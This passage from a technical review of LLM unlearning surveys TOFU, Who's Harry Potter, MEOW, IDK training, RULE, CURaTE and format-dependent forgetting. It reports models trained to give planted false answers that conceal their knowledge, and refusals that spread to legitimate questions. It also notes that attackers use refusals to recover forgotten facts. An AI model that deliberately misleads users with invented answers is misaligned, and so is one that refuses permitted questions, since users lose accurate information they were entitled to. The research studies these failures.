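But forget quality does not take the generated reply into account, and Yuan and colleagues show how far the two can diverge. They tracked their nonsense method over successive passes through the 10 per cent forget set:

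| Passes | Reply about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's parents | Forget quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The true answer, word for word | $2\times10^{-13}$ |
| 2 | Gibberish | 0.29 |
| 3 | Gibberish | $7\times10^{-15}$ |

The second model passes the usual threshold of 0.05 and the third fails it, though a user would find them equally useless. The second passes only because its truth ratio was temporarily within the retain model's range before moving out of it.

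Their other example is harder to interpret. On the 1 per cent forget set, NPO reached a forget quality of 0.92 after nine passes, but 27.5 per cent of its replies still implied the true answer. Yuan and colleagues call this insufficient unlearning, but a model never trained on the forget set also gets some answers right by luck, and the NPO model's ROUGE score of 0.42 is close to the 0.41 they found for a retain model. By the first standard, the NPO model may have unlearned roughly as much as it should.

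The second standard is safe behaviour towards users, and by this standard an invented answer is worse than a refusal. Yuan and colleagues recommend that an unlearned model either avoid the subject or show that it doesn't know. They also argue that matching a retain model makes little sense outside TOFU, because in other settings nobody has a retain model or knows how one would behave. *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter* (2024) includes some of these concerns in its evaluation by scoring models on response quality and hallucination as well as forgetting.

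The two standards conflict less than TOFU suggests. Its retain model had just been fine-tuned on thousands of question-answer pairs about authors, and this kind of training teaches a model to guess, as R-Tuning argued. A chat model that normally admits when it doesn't recognise a name would probably do the same for a forgotten author. A refusal would then satisfy both standards, unless it was a stock phrase that the model uses nowhere else, which would still stand out. LUNAR comes closest to this because it steers the model to decline forget-set questions in the way it already declines others.

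### *Who's Harry Potter?* and generic substitutes

Training on substitute answers began with *Who's Harry Potter?*, in which Eldan and Russinovich (2023) tried to make Llama-2-7B behave as if it had never been trained on the Harry Potter books. They rejected gradient ascent for two reasons. If the text reads "Hello. My name is Harry", penalising the last word mostly damages the model's understanding of the phrase "my name is". And if training does make "Ron" less likely as the name of Harry's best friend, the model switches to "Hermione". They needed a plausible alternative for each token, namely the word that a model not trained on the books would have predicted.

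They estimated it in five steps.

1. Train a copy of the model further on the books. This "reinforced" copy tends towards Harry Potter even without a cue, so it completes "The scar on his" with "forehead".
2. Have GPT-4 list names and phrases peculiar to the books, with a generic replacement for each. The list came to about 1,500 entries. For example, Hogwarts became Mystic Academy and Quidditch became Skyball.
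3. Put the replacements into the text, run the original model on it and record the logits $v_{\text{gen}}$ at each position.
4. Run the reinforced copy on the unaltered text to get the logits $v_{\text{re}}$, and lower the score of every token that this copy favours more strongly:

$$v = v_{\text{gen}} - \alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}(v_{\text{re}}-v_{\text{gen}}).$$

5. Fine-tune the original model on the unaltered text, with the highest-scoring token in $v$ as the target at each position.

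ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the formula can only lower scores. Eldan and Russinovich set $\alpha = 5$. On its own, the second step, which replaces "Harry" with "Jon", would teach the model to write "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'", so they left repeated names out of the loss within each block of text.

The fine-tuning took about one GPU-hour, compared with more than 184,000 for the original training. After the prompt "Harry Potter studies", the probability of "magic" as the next word fell from 0.22 to zero, and "the" became the most likely next word. A score based on how often 300 completions revealed knowledge of the books fell from 0.29 to 0.007, while results on common benchmarks dropped by at most about three percentage points.

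The method almost guaranteed that the new answers would be false, and they were. In them, Harry Potter was a British actor, writer and director, and his best friends were a talking cat and a dragon. Users who ask about the real books therefore get wrong information, even if these answers are arguably what a model might produce if it had never been trained on text about him. *The Frontier of Data Erasure* (2024), a survey, collects replies from the released model which stated that Rowling did not write the series, that no such series existed, and that *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* was a mystery novel by Chris Moriarty.

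The model also retained some of the knowledge. Eldan and Russinovich themselves found a few leaks, including "Mudblood" as the insult for people with non-magical parents. In *Eternal sunshine of the spotless LLM*, a post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, a blogger asked the released model what a muggle was and told it not to make anything up. The model correctly explained that a muggle is a person without magic, but credited the series to Terry Pratchett. Unlearning had left the fact intact but corrupted the attribution, which is about the worst outcome for a rights holder. The blogger reports that the model did well on some other prompts, such as a request for a story about "the boy who lived under the stairs".

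### MEOW and the argument for concealment

MEOW trains on complete false answers instead of these token-by-token guesses. ChatGPT writes several answers to each forget-set question that contradict the true one, which Gu and colleagues call inverted facts. A score called MEMO then measures how well the model already "remembers" each false answer. It gives the model the question $x$ and the opening of the false answer $y$, lets it continue, and compares the continuation with the rest of $y$. With $S$ cut-off points $e_1,\dots,e_S$, placed at regular intervals, and $M(\cdot)$ for the model's continuation,

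$$\text{MEMO}(x,y)=\frac{1}{S}\sum_{i=1}^{S}\text{ROUGE-1}\big(M(x, y_{\le e_i}),\,y_{>e_i}\big),$$

where ROUGE-1 measures the overlap in single words. MEOW keeps the few false answers with the highest scores, or the lowest, depending on the model, and fine-tunes on them with ordinary cross-entropy. It uses neither a retain set nor a reference model.

The results on Llama-2-7B-chat look strong. The table lists forget quality first and model utility second. The two older methods include ordinary training on the retain set.

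| Method | 1% forget set | 5% forget set | 10% forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.00 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.62 |
| DPO with refusals | 0.25 / 0.58 | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.58 / 0.57 | 0.46 / 0.44 | 0.29 / 0.53 |
| MEOW | 0.99 / 0.54 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 0.63 / 0.51 |

On Phi-1.5, MEOW's forget quality was 0.99, 0.47 and 0.80, and utility fell from 0.52 to between 0.39 and 0.47. Much of the benefit comes from the false answers themselves, because forget quality on Llama-2 was still 0.76, 0.71 and 0.59 when they were chosen at random instead of by MEMO.

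Gu and colleagues attribute DPO's low forget quality to refusals that don't match the retain model's outputs. This can't be the whole explanation, since the score isn't calculated from outputs. MEOW also has a built-in advantage, because it trains the model on false answers from a similar source to the ones in TOFU's truth ratio, which directly raises the ratio. Too much of this training should push the ratio past the retain model's, and forget quality did peak at a particular number of false answers, which differed between forget sets. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that this number needs tuning, but tuning it by forget quality requires a retain model, which a company with a real deletion request would not have.

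They also argue that a template refusal looks like deliberate suppression and so shows an attacker which subjects to probe, an objection that does not depend on these scores. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024), which controls the model from outside without changing its weights, gives a vivid example. When asked about a time-travel device given to Hermione, a Llama-2 chat model controlled this way claimed never to have heard of such a thing, while describing itself as giggling nervously and winking. IDK training produces calmer but uniform replies, and researchers have since used such refusals to recover questions that models were trained to forget.

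To support the objection, Gu and colleagues ran two detection tests on the target answers each method trains on for the 5 per cent forget set. One flags answers with a perplexity above 200, which suggests unnatural text. The other flags answers that are too similar in meaning to "Sorry, I don't know".

| Target answers | Flagged for perplexity | Flagged for similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 98.5% | 0.5% |
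| Template refusals | 8% | 70.5% |
| Inverted facts | 15% | 0% |

This evidence is weaker than it appears because the tests used the target answers, not the replies of trained models, and measured detection, not whether an attacker could then extract anything. The similarity test in effect detects refusals, so it would also flag a model that had never known the answer and said so. It identifies unlearning only in a model that otherwise never declines to answer. The refusals were slightly harder to detect than the false facts when the test used perplexity.

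### What planted falsehoods do to users

Yuan and colleagues' arguments against invented answers apply more strongly to planted facts, because the developer has deliberately trained the model to give a wrong answer. In their 2024 preprint, Gu and colleagues listed a possible rise in hallucination among MEOW's limitations. The 2025 version omits this limitation and reports a factuality test instead. On TruthfulQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common misconceptions, accuracy rose from 13.1 per cent before unlearning to 17.5 per cent with MEOW. The model's preference for true answers about real authors and general world facts also grew stronger.

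These results suggest that the false answers did not make the model less accurate about other things. They don't address the complaint about the planted answers, which are false by design. How much that matters depends on who is asking. In Gu and colleagues' example, the unlearned model answers a question about a company's administrator password with a wrong password, which mainly misleads people who should not have the real one. But most people who ask about a public figure or a well-known book have ordinary reasons for asking, and MEOW would mislead them too.

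## Why refusals spread to questions the model should answer

IDK training is meant to make a model refuse only forget-set questions, but it tends to cause over-refusal, where the model also refuses questions it should answer, including those in the retain set. *Confess What You Know* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which Llama-2-7B-chat was trained without a retain loss on TOFU's 10 per cent forget set, which covers twenty invented authors. Before training, the model had ROUGE scores of 0.98 on both the forget set and the retain set, 0.94 on questions about real authors and 0.88 on general world facts. Afterwards, it refused nearly every question and scored about 0.02 on all four.

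### How a refusal carries over

A model answers every question with the same weights, so a change that makes it refuse one question can alter its reply to another. A first-order approximation shows by how much. Suppose one small training step of size $\eta$ raises the log-probability of the refusal $y'$ on a forget-set question $x_F$. On a retain-set question $x_R$, the log-probability of the same refusal then changes by about

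$$\Delta \log p_\theta(y'\mid x_R)\;\approx\;\eta\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y'\mid x_F),\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y'\mid x_R)\big\rangle .$$

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which is large and positive when two gradients point the same way. Kim and colleagues use the same expansion to study gradient ascent. Two questions that differ only in a name produce similar activations, and the refusal has the same words in both cases. The gradients should therefore be nearly parallel, so most of what the model learns on $x_F$ should carry over to $x_R$. Yuan and colleagues argue less formally that the two sets of questions have nearly the same distribution, so training that makes refusals likely on one makes them likely on the other.

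Models trained to admit ignorance, as in R-Tuning, also refuse questions they should answer. *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) attributes this partly to "static conflict", in which questions close together in the model's internal feature space have opposite targets, an answer for one and "I don't know" for the other. It also describes "dynamic conflict", in which fine-tuning can teach a model the answer to a question it first got wrong, while the target remains "I don't know". In IDK training for unlearning, this second conflict is present from the start because the model already knows the answers. The model also can't use unfamiliarity as a cue to refuse, whereas a model trained with R-Tuning can.

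TOFU results from Yuan and colleagues fit this explanation. The table shows ROUGE scores for Llama-2-7B-chat after IDK training with an ordinary retain loss. Lower scores are better in the first results column and worse in the others.

| Forget set | Forget-set authors | Retain-set authors | Real authors | World facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
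| 10% | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

After the short training run on the 1 per cent set, refusals had spread to many questions about the other invented authors but to few about real authors. After the longer run on the 5 per cent set, they had spread to all kinds of questions, even where to find the Eiffel Tower. On the 10 per cent set, the spread affected questions about the invented authors in the retain set slightly less than questions about real authors, probably because the retain loss covers only the invented ones.

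### What the ordinary retain loss misses

The retain loss failed in these runs because it trains the model on the true answer without directly penalizing the refusal. It lowers the probability of a refusal only because the refusal and the true answer compete for the first token of the reply. From the second token on, the loss measures how well the model predicts each token given the preceding part of the true answer. A model can predict these later tokens perfectly even if it would have started its own reply with "I don't know".

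If the answer to the question about how many novels Yevgeny Grimkov has published has 12 tokens, each with a probability of 0.95, the average retain loss is 0.05. If the first token's probability drops to 0.04, as it did for "Carmen" in the earlier example, the model will almost always refuse, but the loss rises only to 0.32. Averaging also gives each token of a refusal more weight, because refusals are usually shorter than answers. The first token accounts for a twelfth of the retain loss on this question but a sixth of the forget loss on a six-token refusal. For an error of the same size, the forget loss therefore pushes twice as hard at the first position, where the model either starts to answer or starts to refuse.

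Timing also matters, according to *Unlearning That Lasts* (Singh, Müller and colleagues, 2025). A retain loss that compares the model with its original version has a gradient of zero when training starts, because the two are identical. The gradient of the forget loss is largest at this point. If $q$ is the probability of the refusal's next token, the absolute values of this gradient over all logits add up to $2(1-q)$, which is close to its maximum of 2 when a refusal is still unlikely. The first updates therefore teach the model to refuse, and the retain loss barely counteracts them until they have done some damage.

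To avoid this, Singh and colleagues replace both losses with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two probability distributions. Their target is the phrase "No idea", repeated until it is as long as the original answer. The gradient of the new forget loss has size

$$q(1-q)\,\log\frac{1+q}{q}.$$

At $q=0.001$ this is 0.007, compared with 2.0 for the usual loss. It peaks at about 0.31 when $q$ is near 0.3, so the push starts small and grows as the retain loss begins to have something to correct. In the experiments, the usual loss damaged the quality of the model's general replies early on, and further training did not restore it. With the new loss, quality stayed almost level. These quality scores come from AlpacaEval, a set of varied instructions, which is a less demanding test of over-refusal than questions that resemble the forget set.

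### Twenty real people

The clearest measurement of over-refusal comes from the experiment in which Yuan and colleagues made Llama-3-8B-Instruct forget 20 real people it knew well. They chose these people from a collection that Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) assembled from Wikipedia for *Learning to Refuse*, with 20 questions about each person. Another 20 people supplied the data for the retain loss. A third group of 20, absent from the training data, tested whether the model could still answer questions about people in general. The table shows utility on this third group and scores on three standard benchmarks: MMLU (a multiple-choice exam), TriviaQA (short factual questions) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

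| Method | Test group | TriviaQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| IDK training, ordinary retain loss | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| DPO, ordinary retain loss | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| DPO, Kullback–Leibler retain loss | 0.00 | 0.08 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| IDK training, answer-preservation loss | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.73 |

A single bad score can bring utility to zero, but in this case the replies themselves collapsed. IDK training with an ordinary retain loss cut the ROUGE score on the test group from 0.78 to 0.0015, but the average token probability of the correct answers rose slightly, from 0.34 to 0.36. The model refused to answer questions about any of these people, even though its knowledge of them, as measured by the retain loss, was as good as before.

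Scores fell far more on TriviaQA than on the other benchmarks. Yuan and colleagues suspect that this is because its short questions and answers closely resemble the forget set. The way the benchmarks are scored probably also contributes. They used the evaluation software's default configuration, which scores MMLU by comparing the probabilities of the four options, so the model cannot refuse. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that users would still get answers. GSM8K is more informative because the model has to write out a solution. Its score barely changed, which suggests that refusals did not spread to long mathematics problems.

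A second version of the experiment separates the two kinds of damage by using LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training small matrices added to them. After IDK training with LoRA and an ordinary retain loss, the TriviaQA score was 0.46, close to the original 0.51, but utility on the test group was still 0.00. The refusals were mostly limited to questions about people, but they applied to everyone, so a developer who ran only general benchmarks would have missed the problem.

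### The answer-preservation loss

Yuan and colleagues propose a retain loss that includes the refusal. For a retain-set question $x$ with correct answer $y$ and a randomly drawn refusal $y'$, the answer-preservation (AP) loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_\theta(y\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

It resembles the DPO loss with the roles reversed, so the true answer is the preferred reply and the refusal is the rejected one. Unlike DPO, it needs no copy of the original model.

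To see what the loss does during training, write $M$ for the logarithm of $p_\theta(y'\mid x)/p_\theta(y\mid x)$. The loss on one question is then $\frac{1}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta M})$, and the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{AP}} = \frac{e^{\beta M}}{1+e^{\beta M}}\,\nabla_\theta M = W\,\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

$$W=\frac{1}{1+\left(\dfrac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}}.$$

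Gradient descent moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction, so each step makes the refusal less likely and the true answer more likely. The weight $W$, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of both effects. With $\beta=0.1$, the value used in the experiments, three ratios give the following values of $W$.

| Probability of answer ÷ probability of refusal | Ratio to the power 0.1 | $W$ |
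|---|---|---|
| $10^{20}$ | 100 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 0.33 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

Ratios as large as $10^{20}$ are possible because the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. At that ratio the model has practically no chance of refusing, and the AP loss hardly affects training. When the answer is 1,000 times likelier than the refusal, the model would still answer almost every time, but the loss acts at a third of its full strength. When the refusal is 1,000 times likelier than the answer, the loss acts at two thirds of its full strength. Like the IDK loss, the AP loss cannot fall below zero, so it does not diverge as gradient ascent does.

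In the experiment with real people, the AP loss raised utility on the test group from 0.00 to 0.53, not far below the original 0.61. But only 44 per cent of replies implied the correct answer, compared with 63 per cent before unlearning, and the TriviaQA score recovered only partly, to 0.34. Forget efficacy was 0.82 with either retain loss, so the AP loss did not weaken forgetting.

The improvement on TOFU was larger. IDK training with the AP loss had a utility of about 0.75 on all three forget sets, compared with 0.67, 0.00 and 0.06 with the ordinary loss, and forget efficacy fell by at most 0.05. The AP loss also raised DPO's utility on the 10 per cent forget set from 0.00 to 0.70, but lowered its forget efficacy from 0.80 to 0.54.

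### Repeated requests and a shrinking retain set

Deletion requests arrive over time, so a developer may have to run unlearning repeatedly. Yuan and colleagues simulated this by removing TOFU's authors in rounds, using the authors not yet removed as the retain set. Over ten rounds of 1 per cent each, IDK training performed well with either retain loss. Every other existing method they tested, including NPO and DPO, brought utility close to zero at some point.

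Utility was harder to preserve when the model had to forget more authors. Over nine rounds of IDK training with the AP loss, each covering another 10 per cent of the authors, utility held at first but fell in the last few rounds and ended near zero. The model could still answer questions about the remaining 10 per cent of authors, but its performance fell on questions about real authors and world facts, which the retain set does not contain.

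Yuan and colleagues suspect that the weight $W$ is responsible. With only a few hundred retained questions, the model can easily learn to answer all of them with near certainty, which makes $W$ about 0.01 (the first row of the table above). The AP loss then has almost no effect, while the forget loss continues to train the model to refuse, and the refusals spread to everything else.

They added random examples from Alpaca, an unrelated collection of general instructions, to the retain set so that it never fell below 2,000 examples. This prevented most of the late decline, but it requires the developer to add data from outside the benchmark and leaves open which data to add and how much. Yuan and colleagues call this a critical issue for their method whenever the forget set is much larger than the retain set.

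### Refusals that name the person

Another approach is to name the person in the refusal. Liu and colleagues replace "I don't know" with templates such as "I'm afraid I can't help with inquiries about NAME". They reason that a generic refusal doesn't require the model to learn whose information it should protect.

They also create extra training questions by swapping names. A question about Robert Burns's nationality becomes one about Darrell Hammond, who is in the forget set, and the target is a refusal that names Hammond. If the new name is in the retain set, such as Brian Eno, the target is the original model's answer to the swapped question. The model is thus trained to refuse a question about one person and answer the same question about another.

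Liu and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using questions about 466 people, a tenth of them in the forget set. They trained on half the questions about each person and tested on the other half. The forget score is the percentage by which accuracy fell on questions about people in the forget set. The retain score is the percentage of the original accuracy that remained on questions about everyone else. Higher is better for both scores.

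| Refusals | Retain loss | Forget score | Retain score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | None | 96.5 | 3.2 |
| Named, with swapped questions | None | 100.0 | 0.1 |
| Generic | Ordinary | 89.7 | 60.6 |
| Named, no swapped questions | Ordinary | 70.7 | 75.7 |
| Named, with swapped questions | Ordinary | 81.1 | 76.3 |
| Generic | Kullback–Leibler | 96.2 | 52.0 |
| Named, with swapped questions | Kullback–Leibler | 93.7 | 67.8 |

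Without a retain loss, the model trained on named refusals was even less likely to answer than the one trained on generic refusals. It can meet its training target by copying the name in the question into the refusal, and it can do the same for people it should discuss. With an ordinary retain loss, named refusals preserved more answers but reduced forgetting, and adding the swapped questions reversed about half of that reduction. The trade-off was better with the Kullback–Leibler loss, which raised the retain score by 16 points while the forget score fell by less than 3.

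The amount of retain data also made a large difference. Like Maini and colleagues, Liu and colleagues used as many retain-set as forget-set examples in each pass, so a small forget set meant few retain examples to protect the model's other answers. With 1 per cent of the people in the forget set and the Kullback–Leibler loss, the retain score was 23 for generic refusals and 28 for named ones. With 20 per cent, generic refusals had a retain score of 75 but a forget score of only 43, while named refusals had a retain score of 71 and a forget score of 94.

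Generic refusals did much less harm in Liu and colleagues' experiment than in Yuan and colleagues', although both used the same model and people from the same collection. Part of the difference is probably that Liu and colleagues tested the model with new questions about people who had mostly appeared in the retain data, whereas Yuan and colleagues asked about people who had not. A retain loss may keep the model answering questions about the people it covers without teaching it to answer questions about people who don't appear in the training data.

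### Learning the boundary by trial and reward

The ordinary retain loss and the AP loss are both computed on replies the model didn't write, whereas reinforcement learning scores the model's own replies. *RULE* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) treats unlearning as finding the boundary between questions to refuse and questions to answer, and trains the model in two stages.

They start with ordinary IDK training on a small part of the forget set. A chat model almost never refuses harmless questions spontaneously, so without this stage there would be hardly any refusals to reward. The resulting model refuses too much. They then have GPT-4o-mini rewrite the forget-set questions with a different name, for example turning one about Stephen King into one about J.K. Rowling. The model writes several replies to each question of either kind, an automatic rule scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring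 replies more likely. With the weights they chose, the rule gives these rewards:

| Question about | Reply | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stephen King | Refusal that mentions King | 1 |
| Stephen King | Refusal that does not mention him | 0.5 |
| Stephen King | Ordinary answer that mentions him | 0.5 |
| J.K. Rowling | Answer close to the original model's | 1 |
| J.K. Rowling | Some other answer | 0.5 |
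| J.K. Rowling | Refusal | 0 |

The model now loses a reward directly when it refuses a question about Rowling, whatever probability it gives to the words of the true answer. Oddly, an answer that reveals facts about King earns as much as a refusal that leaves out his name. A refusal that names him is still the best reply, because it earns the full reward.

The tests ran Llama-3-8B-Instruct on RWKU, a benchmark of questions about famous people. Scores are ROUGE values out of 100, and they should be low for people the model was meant to forget and high for related subjects it should still know.

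| Model | Forgotten people | Related subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.9 | 87.6 |
| First stage only | 57.1 | 77.4 |
| Both stages | 27.7 | 73.7 |
| Second stage only | 71.4 | 85.2 |
| Both stages, without the look-alike questions | 19.9 | 23.6 |

For the last row, Zhang and colleagues replaced the look-alike questions with questions about another person whom the model was meant to remember. Training still included questions the model should answer, but no longer included pairs that differed only in the name, and over-refusal returned. This is good evidence that retain data helps most when its questions closely resemble those in the forget set.

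RULE needed only about 12 per cent of the forget set and 8 per cent as much retain data as competing methods. NPO with a Kullback–Leibler retain loss preserved more knowledge of related subjects, scoring 77.6, 4 points more than RULE, but it also scored 45.4 on the people it was meant to forget. RULE also depends on another model to write good look-alike questions, a limitation that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

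### A detector outside the model

If refusals spread because all questions share the same weights, one way to prevent this is to leave the weights unchanged. *CURaTE* (Bae, Lee and Yang, 2026) puts a separate detector in front of the model. The detector stores each deletion request as an embedding, a vector that represents the meaning of a text. When a user asks a question, the detector compares the question's embedding with the stored ones. If the similarity to the closest match exceeds a threshold, the user gets a ready-made refusal. Otherwise the question goes to the unaltered model.

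The detector has the same difficulty as IDK training, because it must separate questions that look alike. Bae and colleagues train it in advance on pairs made from ordinary search questions. Some pairs are paraphrases with the same answer. Others share most of their wording but ask different things. For a batch $T$ of pairs $(q,q')$, with $t=1$ for paraphrases and $t=0$ for look-alikes, the loss is

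$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{2|T|}\sum_{(q,q',t)\in T}\Big[t\,d(q,q')^2+(1-t)\max\big(0,\,m-d(q,q')\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two embeddings (1 minus their cosine similarity) and $m$ is a margin. The first term reduces the distance between paraphrases, and the second increases the distance between look-alikes until it reaches $m$.

Averaged over four benchmarks, the detector caught 93 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and 90 per cent of its refusals were correct. When Bae and colleagues trained it on randomly paired questions instead of look-alikes, it caught nearly all the questions it should refuse, but only 58 per cent of its refusals were correct. Over-refusal therefore also occurs in a detector trained without look-alikes.

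On TOFU, they processed deletion requests in three stages. Their method's ROUGE score on the retain set stayed between 0.96 and 0.97, compared with 0.97 before unlearning, while IDK training scored between 0.80 and 0.87. Those IDK scores are much higher than the 0.01 and 0.14 that Yuan and colleagues found on their larger forget sets, so the damage from IDK training evidently depends heavily on how it is run.

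The contrast was sharper on TruthfulQA, where the model had to stop answering questions about common misconceptions. Bae and colleagues added harmless questions that closely resembled the forbidden ones. The unaltered model scored about 0.69 to 0.71 on these. IDK training reduced that score to 0.06 after the first stage and 0.03 after the third. It also cut the score on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, from 0.83 to 0.32. With the detector, the model scored 0.59 to 0.61 on the harmless look-alike questions. The detector still did worst on these questions, since it lowered the CommonsenseQA score by only about 0.01.

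On another benchmark, where each stage included deletion requests from three people, the detector took an average of 0.04 seconds to process a stage, compared with about three minutes for IDK training. However, the information stays in the model, and anyone who obtains the weights can run the model without the detector. Bae and colleagues say they aim to control what the model reveals, not to erase it, so their method is purely suppression. They did not test deliberate attempts to fool the detector, or the thousands or millions of requests that a real service might receive.

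### Asking a model to forget what it never knew

People who file deletion requests cannot see what a model has memorised about them, so they may leave out facts it has memorised and include facts it was never trained on. Kim and colleagues tested both mistakes on TOFU. They trained Llama-2-7B-chat on ten facts about each of 20 authors, then used gradient ascent to unlearn five of the ten. In a second run, the forget set also contained five facts per author that the model had never been trained on.

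In the first run, the five known facts that the request omitted faded no faster than facts about unrelated authors, so forgetting one fact about a person did not spread to other facts about the same person. In the second run, the extra facts considerably damaged answers on the retain set. After 60 steps, the average probability of correct answers there had fallen from 0.995 to 0.41, compared with 0.66 without the extra facts.

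The gradients suggest why refusals spread. The update for a known fact overlaps little with the gradient of the retain set, presumably because it changes something specific to the author the fact is about. For an unknown fact, the model has nothing specific to change, so the update overlaps broadly with everything the model should keep. Gradient ascent makes this worse because its updates are largest for answers that are already improbable.

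The remedy that Kim and colleagues propose, CONFS, builds the forget set from the model's own statements. It asks the model what it knows about a person, breaks the replies into single facts, asks follow-up questions about them and keeps only what the model repeats consistently. They compared it with two other ways of building a forget set without access to the training data. The more unknown facts a set contained, the more the loss on retained questions rose after gradient ascent:

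| Forget set | Share of facts never taught | Rise in retain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Model freely recalls questions and answers | 91% | 3.53 |
| Method from the RWKU benchmark | 68% | 0.31 |
| CONFS | 54% | 0.11 |

Even with CONFS, the model had not been taught more than half of the requested facts, so the mismatch is hard to avoid.

It is less clear how far the finding applies to IDK training. The IDK loss does not contain the true answer, so it pushes just as hard towards a refusal whether or not the model knows the fact. Kim and colleagues ran IDK training with each kind of forget set, without a retain loss, and the ROUGE score on the retain set was never above 0.05. Matching the forget set more closely to the model's knowledge did not stop the refusals from spreading.

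## Where the refusal fails: other formats, follow-up questions and other languages

A model may refuse questions about people it should still discuss, yet state a fact it was trained to forget when the question is in a different format. Both failures have much the same cause, because refusals spread most easily between questions with similar wording. Two TOFU questions about different authors share nearly all their wording, but a plain question and a multiple-choice question about the same author may share little more than the name. Refusals can therefore spread more easily to questions about other people than to questions about the same person in another format.

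In a multiple-choice version of the question about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the correct answer might be "B", a token that appears in none of the training targets. The loss does not directly lower the probability of "B", and it does not require the model to forget the link between Montenegro and Historical Fiction that makes "B" correct.

If training had removed a fact, the model would lack it in every format. Reliably correct answers in one format are therefore enough to show that the weights still hold the fact, while a refusal in another format shows very little about whether they do.

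### The same fact in four formats

Ye, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent*, call this dependence "form-dependent bias". Their benchmark tests whether a model has forgotten 200 well-known people by measuring the probability it gives to the correct answer in four formats. A plain question might ask for Stephen King's pseudonym. A fill-in-the-blank item leaves the word "author" out of a sentence about him, and a multiple-choice item offers four words for the same gap. In the fourth format, the model spells its answer letter by letter, which requires different tokens from those in the training text.

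IDK training used only plain questions. The table gives average probabilities for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in per cent. The last two columns show how far the probability fell relative to its starting value.

| Format | Before | After | Fall, people to forget | Fall, people to keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 46.1 | 19.3 | 58% | 48% |
| Fill in the blank | 77.5 | 51.1 | 34% | 29% |
| Spelled-out answer | 42.5 | 34.3 | 19% | 14% |
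| Multiple choice | 71.5 | 67.4 | 6% | 5% |

The effect shrinks as the format differs more from the training questions, and it almost vanishes for multiple choice. Even on plain questions, most of the fall also occurred for people the model was supposed to remember (last column), which is just as damaging. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model has overfitted to the task format instead of identifying which knowledge to refuse.

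DPO with refusals behaved similarly, with a fall of 49 per cent on plain questions but only 4 per cent on multiple choice. Gradient ascent and NPO, which trained on running text about each person, worked about equally well on plain questions and blanks, but their effect dropped to about 20 per cent on multiple choice. On a second model, Mistral-7B, the gap for IDK training was smaller (33 per cent against 11), and the probability of spelled-out answers rose slightly.

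These probabilities are absolute, so they are more informative than multiple-choice accuracy. If the refusal had carried over and taken 90 per cent of the probability, the correct letter would have fallen from 71.5 to about 7 per cent. It would still have been more probable than the other three, so a test that compares only the letters would have shown no change in accuracy. In this experiment the correct letter kept nearly all of its probability, so the refusal hardly carried over. On general benchmarks, Ye and colleagues, like Yuan and colleagues, found little change on MMLU and a marked decline on TriviaQA.

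Smaller changes of wording matter too. In *Erasing Without Remembering* (2025), Llama-2-7B still gave reworded versions of the true answers a probability of up to 17 per cent after unlearning on TOFU's 1 per cent forget set. The probabilities tended to be higher when the question was reworded too. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* adds that a fact may persist through correlated facts that a forget set of isolated questions does not cover.

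Ye and colleagues' remedy edits one weight matrix so that the model represents Stephen King as someone else, such as Donald Trump. The probability of the correct answer fell by 71 per cent on plain questions but by only 25 per cent on multiple choice, where the correct letter still had a probability of 54 per cent. For people the model was meant to remember, the fall was no more than 8 per cent. The edited model gives false answers, describing King as a businessman and the 45th president. The researchers also tried redirecting King's representation towards a refusal. That variant worked best on plain questions and varied more between formats than the original method, so some of the format problem remains even when the refusal comes from editing the representation.

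### A benchmark for honest unlearning

*Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the one behind MEOW) examines what happens when someone questions the refusal itself. It starts from a common definition of honesty in language models, that a model should recognise what it does and doesn't know and express this consistently.

They turn this into two requirements for unlearning. The model must stay useful and honest on everything it should keep. On the forget set, it must have lost the knowledge, say so, and keep saying so when asked again. A reply fails if it confidently reconstructs the forgotten fact or makes up a substitute. It also fails if the model admits ignorance once but drops the admission after a paraphrase or a mild follow-up. The invented answers of *Who's Harry Potter?* are dishonest by this definition, no matter how well they hide the model's knowledge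 of the books.

The benchmark tests nine methods on the biology questions from WMDP. One method is IDK training with Yuan and colleagues' answer-preservation (AP) loss. Five are forms of gradient ascent, including NPO and SimNPO. The other three are RMU, its variant BLUR, and the method that trains a model to give every token the same probability.

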